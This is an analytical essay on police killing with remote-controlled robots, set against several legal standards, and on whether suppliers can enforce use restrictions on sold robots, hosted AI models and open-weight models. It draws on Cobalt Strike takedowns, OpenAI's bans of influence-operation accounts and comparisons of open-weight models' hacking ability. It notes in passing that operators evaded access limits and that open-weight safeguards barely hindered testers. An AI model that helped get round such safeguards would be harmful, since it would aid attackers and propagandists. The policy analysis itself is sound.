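A judge or manufacturer who applied the code to an armed police robot would have to decide when the police may kill with it. People who think existing law is enough would say the police may do so whenever they could lawfully have shot the suspect. But an officer who shoots someone is often close enough to be shot, while an officer steering a robot may be in no danger.

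### The argument from the operator's safety

Officers often explain a killing by saying that they feared for their lives. An operator at a safe distance can't say this, so self-defence no longer justifies the killing. If the suspect fires at the robot, the police lose only equipment. The operator can also stop the robot and watch, whereas an officer in a doorway may have to shoot at once or die. Because remote control gives the police this time, a killing that they could have put off is harder to justify.

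In *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment*, a UCLA Law Review article, Wanebo (2018) points out that American law has adjusted to new police weapons before. For most of the country's first century, police carried no guns, so an officer who killed an escaping felon was usually within the felon's reach. Guns let officers kill people who were running away and threatened nobody, which was one reason the Supreme Court abandoned the old rule on killing fleeing felons in *Garner*. Wanebo thinks the law should adjust again now that police can kill from around a corner.

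The operator's safety does not make anyone else safe, though. While Jeremy Borchardt steered the Dallas robot, other officers had to guard both ends of the hallway, and Micah Johnson had been shooting at them. Other people were elsewhere in the building. The police may use deadly force to protect any of these people.

Officers do not have to put themselves in danger before they may shoot. A police sniper can be hundreds of yards from the target, and nobody thinks the distance makes the shot illegal. A rule that required the shooter to be in danger would encourage departments to put officers where a gunman could hit them.

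These replies refute the claim that an operator who is out of danger may never kill, but they are weaker against the argument about time. If a robot can take over from the officers watching a suspect, waiting endangers fewer people and there is less reason to kill him now. The Dallas police did not use their robot this way.

### Whether distance makes killing easier

Some critics of military drones argue that people kill more readily when they don't directly see the result. If this is true of police officers, courts might have reason to judge a robot's operator more strictly than an officer at the scene. In Verdict, Dorf doubted the critics' claim, noting that drone operators may see their targets at least as clearly as the pilots of manned bombers do, and that many killers in the Rwandan genocide used machetes and clubs.

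The Rwandan genocide shows that being close to the victim doesn't prevent killing, but people might still find killing easier from a distance. Comparing police robot operators with bomber pilots doesn't help much either, because the alternative to the robot is usually an officer in the same building.

A robot could make officers more restrained, since they can look twice without putting themselves in danger. It could also lead to mistakes, because a camera may miss what a person in the room would see or hear. There are too few known cases of police use to tell which effect is larger. American police are known to have killed only one person with a robot, and the drone strikes in Haiti do not show what the same operators would have done on the ground.

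A useful study would put police officers through the same simulated standoff in person and by camera, and compare how often they fired, how long they waited and how often they mistook a harmless movement for an attack. A special legal rule based on the psychology of remote operators would need this kind of evidence.

### The factors Wanebo would add

Wanebo does not propose a rule only for robots. His "Dallas test" would add four questions to the *Graham* factors whenever officers had time to think:

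- How long did they have to decide?
- Was a less-lethal option available, practical and likely to work, and did they consider it?
- Was the situation stable enough for them to use the time they had? (A car chase can last for hours while the officers in it still have to react from second to second.)
- Was the suspect an imminent threat, or only in a position to become one?

Wanebo departs most from ordinary doctrine on alternatives to deadly force. Wanebo agrees that courts should not demand the gentlest method from police who must decide in a split second, but thinks they should be less lenient when police had hours to decide.

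Wanebo thinks courts should at least look at the alternatives, even in a sudden attack. Suppose a man charges at an officer with a baseball bat, and she drops a bottle of water to draw her pistol and shoot him. Shooting him is probably reasonable. It is much less reasonable if she drops a beanbag shotgun that was already aimed at him and would have stopped him. Wanebo complains that many courts would treat the two cases alike, because they consider only the force she used.

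Wanebo would also be stricter about threats that have not yet materialised. Judges often accept an officer's reasonable guess about what a suspect might do next. He would give that guess much less weight if the officer had two hours to think rather than two seconds. He cites the case of Laquan McDonald, a teenager whom a Chicago officer shot 16 times. McDonald was carrying a small knife and had ignored orders to stop, but he was moving away from the police and attacking nobody.

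Wanebo at first felt that the Dallas police had executed Johnson in revenge. After working through the factors, he concluded instead that the killing was reckless but reasonable. It was reckless because only Johnson could have told the police where his supposed bombs were, and because the explosion might have set off any he was carrying. Wanebo still thought it reasonable because the police could fairly see every alternative as worse.

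He applies the test more leniently than its terms allow. The test is whether officers considered the alternatives, but he admits that it is unclear whether the Dallas police thought about tear gas as he does. He supplies the reasoning for them, although he criticises judges for justifying police decisions after the fact.

### *Barnes v. Felix* and the hours before a killing

Wanebo also objected that some courts looked only at the moment when an officer used force. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). In April 2016, Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes started to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill. Two seconds later, he fired into the car without being able to see inside, killing Barnes.

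The lower courts ruled for Felix because he could reasonably have thought he was in danger during those two seconds. Under the rule of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, they could not consider anything earlier, including his decision to jump onto the car.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this rule. Judges must consider all relevant events leading up to the use of force, however far back they go, although the situation at the moment of the shooting will often matter most. Earlier events can help either side. The Court cited a case in which police shot a driver whose car had almost stopped. The shooting was lawful partly because he had just led them on a dangerous chase and was still trying to get away.

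If Johnson's family had sued soon after the killing, the Fifth Circuit's old rule would have applied. It is unclear which moment a judge would have examined, because the police chief, David Brown, approved the plan well before the explosion. After *Barnes*, the police could rely on Johnson's murders, threats and gunfire earlier that evening, and his family could point to the hours of talks, the guarded exits and the false promise of a phone.

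A judge could also ask whether anyone checked, just before the explosion, that the reasons for killing Johnson still applied. If he had thrown down his rifle when the robot appeared, Brown's earlier approval would not have justified setting off the charge.

*Barnes* does not say that a planned killing needs a stronger justification than a sudden one. The U.S. Supreme Court also left open whether it matters that an officer helped create the danger. That question could become important if police used a robot to corner someone and then killed him because he panicked.

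Four justices wrote separately to stress that an officer has only seconds to choose between bad options when a driver suddenly pulls away. Such time pressure is a weak reason for leniency in Dallas because, by Wanebo's account, Brown decided to authorise the bomb while on the way to a hospital to meet the families of the dead officers.

### Rules that require necessity

Federal law requires a killing to be reasonable, while some other rules require it to be necessary. The California Legislature's *AB392* (2019) says officers should use deadly force "only when necessary in defense of human life". They must use other available resources and techniques when reasonably safe and feasible. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Penal Code § 835a* (2026) shows that the necessity requirement survived a 2025 amendment.

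Sources disagree about how much the law changed the standard for deadly force. Lexipol, a company that supplies policies to police departments, argued in its *Client Alert* (2019) that the key part of the law essentially mirrors *Graham*. But Machefsky, in *The California Act to Save [Black] Lives?*, writes that the law raised the state's standard for justifiable killings by police.

Lexipol is right that courts still judge what a reasonable officer would have believed. The San Diego County Sheriff's Department's *Legal Affairs Update* (2019) quotes the central clause, which requires an officer to "reasonably" believe that deadly force is necessary, so force based on a reasonable mistake can still be lawful. But the duty to use safe and feasible alternatives goes further than federal law and matters most when the police have time to look for them.

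The European Court of Human Rights also examines how officials planned an operation. On 6 March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The soldiers believed that the three could set off a car bomb by remote control. But they had no weapons or detonator with them, and their car held no bomb, although the authorities later found their explosives in Spain. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the Court held by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated their right to life.

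Under the European Convention on Human Rights, lethal force must be "absolutely necessary" and strictly proportionate to a permitted aim, such as defending people from violence. The Court faulted how officials ran the operation, but not the soldiers for acting on an honest belief based on what their superiors had told them. Officials had let the suspects enter Gibraltar, passed on guesses about the bomb as certainties, and relied on soldiers trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead. The nine dissenting judges thought the majority was relying on hindsight, since officials who feared a car bomb had to plan for the worst.

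The case resembles Dallas in some ways. The Dallas police also had to allow for bombs that turned out not to exist, and a pound of explosive beside a man leaves little chance of only wounding him. A European court would ask how Brown had assessed the bomb claim, whether the plan gave Johnson a chance to surrender, and why Brown gave guidance only about the explosive. However, the suspects in the British case were unarmed when the soldiers shot them, while Johnson had a rifle and had just killed five people.

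The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), a set of guidelines for governments, allow police to kill intentionally with firearms only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Police should try non-violent means first, as far as possible. They should give a warning before using firearms, unless it would be too dangerous or clearly pointless.

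The principles on restraint and non-violent means apply to all force, including bombs. The rule on intentional killing mentions only firearms, so a lawyer could argue that it does not cover a bomb, but it would be strange to give police more freedom with explosives than with guns.

The UN principles also say that governments should equip police with a broad range of weapons, including less-lethal ones. A department that has only explosives to put on its robot might therefore be at fault before a standoff begins. Wanebo similarly argues that under American law, officers cannot use a weapon they don't have, but its absence may be evidence of an unreasonable policy.

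### Dallas with one fact changed

Applying California law, the European Convention and the UN principles to the facts of the Dallas killing helps show where the standards differ, although none of them would have governed an American lawsuit over it. The results below are predictions, and each row after the first changes only one fact.

| Facts | Federal law | Wanebo's Dallas test | California | European Convention | UN principles |
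|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they were | Probably lawful | Lawful, in his view | Probably lawful if gas and waiting were too dangerous | Uncertain because of the planning | Uncertain |
| No claim of bombs | Probably lawful | Could go either way | Uncertain | Probably unlawful | Probably a breach |
| Hostage beside Johnson | Force lawful, bomb probably not | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Effective less-lethal payload | Possibly lawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably a breach |
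| Johnson fully contained | Doubtful | Lawful if the bomb claim was credible | Doubtful | Probably unlawful unless police had tested the bomb claim | Probably a breach on the same condition |

Even if Johnson had not claimed to have bombs, the police could have argued that he might charge at them, the reason Brown stressed. A federal court would probably have accepted this, given the murders and the later gunfire. Wanebo is less sure. He infers that the officers had fairly good cover, because Johnson shot at them several times over four hours without hitting anyone. If the threat had been limited to the hallway, he writes, the question of imminent danger might have counted against the police.

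His inference about cover is doubtful, because WFAA later reported that Johnson's bullets had gone through the drywall. But his conclusion depends heavily on a bomb claim that the police had little way to check. Without that claim, the European and UN standards would probably require better evidence that waiting was too dangerous.

If Johnson had been about to shoot a hostage, every one of these standards would probably have let the police kill him. But the bomb would have been very hard to defend, because it would probably have killed the hostage too. In Verdict, Dorf accepts that police in a hostage crisis may have to risk some innocent lives to prevent more deaths. That reasoning would not justify a bomb if the hostage was the only person in immediate danger. A robot that could fire one accurate shot would be easier to justify, although many people find a gun on a robot more alarming.

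A less-lethal weapon would have had to be workable as well as available, and Wanebo considers several that the Dallas police might have used against Johnson. A stun gun needed a clear line of sight and might have failed against his body armour. A flash-bang would have disoriented him for only a few seconds, and officers would still have had to rush him. The robot could have carried tear gas, but Johnson might have charged out through it.

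Such weapons can also kill. In 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre with an anaesthetic gas that killed more than a hundred hostages.

The standards differ most if the police had a payload that would clearly have disabled Johnson safely. Federal law would treat that option as one factor among many, so the police might still win. Wanebo argues that officers with time to put a bomb on a robot would presumably have time to put a less-lethal weapon on it. Under his test, choosing the bomb would probably be unreasonable. California would require the police to use the safer option if it was feasible, and the European and UN standards would probably lead to the same result. A statute that banned less-lethal weapons on robots but allowed killing in emergencies would remove the safer option.

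If every officer had been behind solid cover, nobody else had been in the building, and Johnson could not have got out, his past crimes alone would not have justified killing him. Wanebo mentions a similar case three months later in Palm Springs, California. A man shot three officers, killing two, and then fired at a SWAT team from his home. Police captured him alive after 12 hours. Waiting for such a gunman to surrender can work, though this case does not show that Johnson would have done so.

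The bomb claim would then have been the only reason left to kill him. Wanebo argues that Johnson might have detonated a bomb by mobile phone at any moment. By that reasoning, the police would have been justified in killing him even if he was trapped. Wanebo acknowledges that bomb threats are almost always empty but thinks Johnson's record made this one credible. Even so, a court should be wary of letting a suspect's bomb claim make it easier to justify killing him when he is trapped. It would do better to examine how carefully officials had assessed the danger, as the European judges did in *McCann*.

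### What would settle the disagreement

Better records of past standoffs would answer some of these questions. They could show how often gunmen who have already killed someone charge at the police, and how often gas makes them surrender or attack. If such gunmen rarely charge at officers who have good cover, Brown's fear was a weak reason to kill, but if they often do, his decision looks better under every standard. Courts could also decide how much it matters that the police had alternatives or helped to create the danger.

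Records and rulings would not settle how much risk officers should accept to spare a man who has murdered five people. A robot can reduce that risk, but someone who thinks officers should accept almost none will approve of the Dallas killing even if Johnson was unlikely to charge at them.

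## Whether use restrictions can be enforced once a tool is sold or released

A supplier trying to enforce a ban on harmful use has to notice that someone has broken the ban, find out who, and stop them. It often doesn't know who did the harm or what they used, whereas a court judging a police killing usually knows both. Even if the supplier stops someone, that person may get much the same thing from another supplier.

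| Step | Hosted model | Sold robot | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the breach | The developer can examine requests, unless it has agreed not to keep them | The maker may learn of it only from the news, because the owner can keep the robot offline | The developer learns of it only if the user or somebody else reveals it |
| Identify the user | Account details help, but may be false | The maker knows the first buyer, but perhaps not the next | Anyone can pass on a copy |
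| Stop the use | The developer closes the account | The maker can disable a robot that connects to it, or refuse repairs | The developer has to find the user and go to court |
| Prevent a switch | Other hosted models and open-weight models are available | Other makers sell similar robots | The user can keep the copy and has no need to switch |

A closed model does not always have the advantages in the first column. Anthropic cannot see or shut off the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so it can enforce use restrictions there no better than the maker of a robot that never goes online.

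Late enforcement also helps more against ongoing harms than against single events. It would have come too late in Dallas, but a propaganda campaign or a ransomware gang, which locks victims' computers and demands payment, may continue for years, so stopping it partway is still useful.

### Cobalt Strike

The best figures on stopping criminals from using a tool they already have concern Cobalt Strike, a program for testing computer security. Professionals use it to simulate attacks on a client's network and find what needs fixing, but criminals also use it for real attacks. They often run "cracked" copies, which are older versions altered to work without a licence.

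Attackers used a cracked copy of the tool to help them hijack more than 80 per cent of the Irish health service's computer system in 2021, according to Microsoft. The company also estimated that hackers had used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years. This estimate covers attempts, so it does not show how many people or organisations were harmed.

In April 2023 Microsoft took legal action against illegal copies of Cobalt Strike, a legitimate product. It acted together with Fortra, which has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, and Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about cyber threats. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* contrasts this with the company's earlier operations, which had disrupted the servers behind a particular family of malicious software.

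When attackers infect a computer using Cobalt Strike, they control it through a server on the internet. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, a court order let the three organisations notify the relevant internet providers and cyberattack emergency teams so that they could help take the servers offline. Taking a server offline cuts attackers off from the computers they have infected, even if nobody knows who the attackers are.

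The police joined in with Operation Morpheus, a three-year investigation led by Britain's National Crime Agency. Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024) records that it ended in a week of coordinated action from 24 to 28 June 2024. The agency says the operation targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and that 593 were offline by the end of the week. That is 86 per cent of the servers the police knew about, but the figure excludes any they had not found and does not show how many criminals had rented a new server a week later.

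In March 2025 Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, reported that the number of unauthorised copies in the wild had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. Fortra also helped to run the campaign to take those copies down. TechTarget's *Cobalt Strike abuse drops 80% following takedown campaign* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%* both attribute the figure to Fortra, so they are not independent evidence for it.

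The partners also reported that attackers' "dwell time" in the United States had dropped to less than a week. Here the term probably means how long an illegal copy stayed online after somebody spotted it, because Yahoo Finance's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) quotes an explanation that attributes the drop to automated takedown notices sent to hosting companies. "Dwell time" usually means how long an intruder stays inside a victim's network.

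The campaign probably made cracked copies scarcer, since hundreds of servers went offline in one week. Whether it prevented attacks is much less certain. Fortra's percentage covers only copies that somebody observed, so it would also have fallen if criminals had hidden their servers better. A gang that switched to a different hacking tool would have disappeared from Fortra's count even if it attacked just as often.

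Cobalt Strike was also a favourable case for enforcement. Criminals had to connect its servers to the internet, where investigators could look for them, and hosting companies in many countries were willing to act. Fortra owned the code, while the developer of an open-weight model may not hold a copyright in the weights. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer to plan an attack may leave nothing online for an investigator to find. A second-hand robot with a gun on its back may also leave no trace online, although people may see it if its owner takes it outside.

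### OpenAI's bans of October 2026

The developer of a hosted model can see much more of how it is used. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one apparently run from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes how both groups spread propaganda through false fronts, such as a think tank or a journalist that the operators had invented or secretly controlled.

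*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian group that ran a self-described research centre in Latin America. The group hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

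The Iranian group pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The group's social media comments attracted little attention.

All this happened before the bans. The earliest of the Iranian group's articles dates from July 2025, about 15 months before the bans. OpenAI may have noticed the group sooner than that gap suggests, because the group may have started using ChatGPT after July 2025, and a company may watch an operation for a while to learn more before acting. But the fake journalists were getting published for much of those 15 months. OpenAI did not name the outlets, so it is hard for others to check the articles or measure their readership.

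OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the operators got round this with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes another group that had done the same and lost its accounts in August. The October group wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian, and OpenAI saw signs of a link to a successor of the Wagner Group's propaganda network, but it did not attribute the campaign to a specific organisation. It also did not identify who was behind the Iranian accounts.

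The bans also presumably had a limited effect, because both campaigns could continue without ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to produce campaign material. Much of what the research centre published was apparently the genuine work of its local staff. OpenAI thought that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

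Those internal reports helped OpenAI by exposing campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). OpenAI would never have seen the reports if the operators had used an open-weight model on their own computers. Publishing the findings may have damaged the operation more than closing the accounts did, since editors and local staff now know what to look for.

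### Switching to an open-weight model

A user who loses access to a hosted model can download an open-weight one, though it will usually be slightly worse. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index of general ability, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The best closed model scored 368.

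The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Other leading open-weight models were 71 to 175 days behind when they were released. Raschka points out that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, but a banned user could not have used those anyway.

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, Barry ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for such work. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

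The two estimates do not contradict each other, because they measure different abilities and Epoch AI made its comparison before Kimi K3.1 Pro was available. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, close to Raschka's figure.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two leading open-weight models did about as well in hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An attacker could also save money by switching to an open-weight model. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with one of the open-weight models and $1.19 with the other. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

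In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out an intrusion. Like Cobalt Strike, it was originally meant for testing defences. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers illegally sell access to hosted models.

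Developers of hosted models can also have trouble identifying users, because they may see only the reseller's account. It is unclear how many attackers bought access through resellers and how many ran open-weight models. The NCSC named six of the attack programs and said that "different tools come and go". If so, a campaign like the one against Cobalt Strike might remove one of these programs without much reducing the number of attacks.

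### Whether a delay is worth having

If a banned user can get an equally good model a few months later, a use restriction on a hosted model mainly delays that user. The usefulness of the delay depends on what people can do in that time.

In cybersecurity, defenders can do a lot before attackers have models as good as the best closed ones. AISI calls this gap "preparation time", which defenders can use to find and fix weaknesses with those models. Software companies seem to be doing this on a large scale. The head of the NCSC said that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

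But a fix protects only those who have installed it, and publishing one can show attackers where the weakness is. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has doubted that the delay prevents a catastrophe. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits his earlier argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos Preview had leaked. That model's hacking ability had alarmed many people in April. By the time he revisited the argument, GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of new harm. Later in October, after a wave of critical vulnerabilities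 became public, he largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it.

His evidence does not really test the value of a delay. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had had months to repair their software using Mythos Preview and similar models. We would expect a quiet month after that whether or not the delay had worked, so we cannot infer from it what a leak in April would have done.

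AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, anyone may be able to download a model with this ability by about the spring of 2027. Until then, use restrictions on the hosted models are worth enforcing even imperfectly, as long as they do not also block defenders, as they did when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems.

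A delay helps less against other kinds of misuse. Open-weight models could already give the Russian and Iranian propagandists the help they needed with articles and internal reports. No software update protects people against a nerve agent, although a delay could give governments time to tighten controls on the ingredients. A police force that cannot arm one company's robot may be able to buy another company's straight away.

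### Which control could have stopped each case

The table below shows how four kinds of control apply to four cases. For the consumer drone, the assumed user is a criminal who armed it. For MegaSyn, it is someone with bad intentions who repeated the company's search for poisons, because the company's own exercise harmed nobody.

| Case | Law against the use | Supplier's terms | Cutting off access | Limit built into the tool |
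|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas robot | Probably, if it had no emergency exception: police chiefs rarely defy a clear ban | Unlikely: the chief would have risked a breach of contract to protect his officers | No: the maker would have found out afterwards | Unlikely: a bomb-disposal robot has to carry explosives |
| Armed consumer drone | Sometimes: police could arrest someone who was still building it | No: a person planning a killing will ignore them | Unlikely: the maker cannot see what the drone is carrying | Unlikely: a geofence restricts places, and a small bomb can weigh as little as a camera |
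| MegaSyn search | Unlikely: nobody outside would notice it | Unlikely: a would-be poisoner would ignore them | Only if the program was hosted: the host could see the new scoring goal | Unlikely: the program needs toxicity data to find safe drugs |
| Military use of Llama | Unlikely: US export rules have traditionally exempted published technology | No: Meta's terms already forbade it | Only if Meta had hosted the model, and then users might have hidden who they were | Unlikely: the researchers could retrain the model on their own military data |

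A law would have worked best in the Dallas case because the user was a public body that was easy to find and had a great deal to lose. In the two AI cases, the best option would have been for the supplier to host the tool on its own computers, where it would have had a chance to see the misuse. But hosting Llama only on Meta's computers would have denied it to every legitimate user who wanted to run it privately.

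These entries are judgments, and better records could overturn some of them. For Cobalt Strike, the most useful figure would be the number of attacks before and after the crackdown, broken down by tool. If attacks with other tools rose as cracked copies disappeared, the campaign mostly led criminals to switch tools, but if total attacks fell, it protected people.

AI companies could publish how long each banned account had been breaking the rules and how many banned users came back. No single company can see where the rest of those users went, so several companies would have to compare records, or investigators would have to examine seized computers. Robot makers could report each time they disabled a machine or refused to repair it because of misuse. To measure how much a delay helps, investigators would need to record which model an attacker used, when a comparable open-weight model became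 available, and whether the victim could have installed a fix before the attack.
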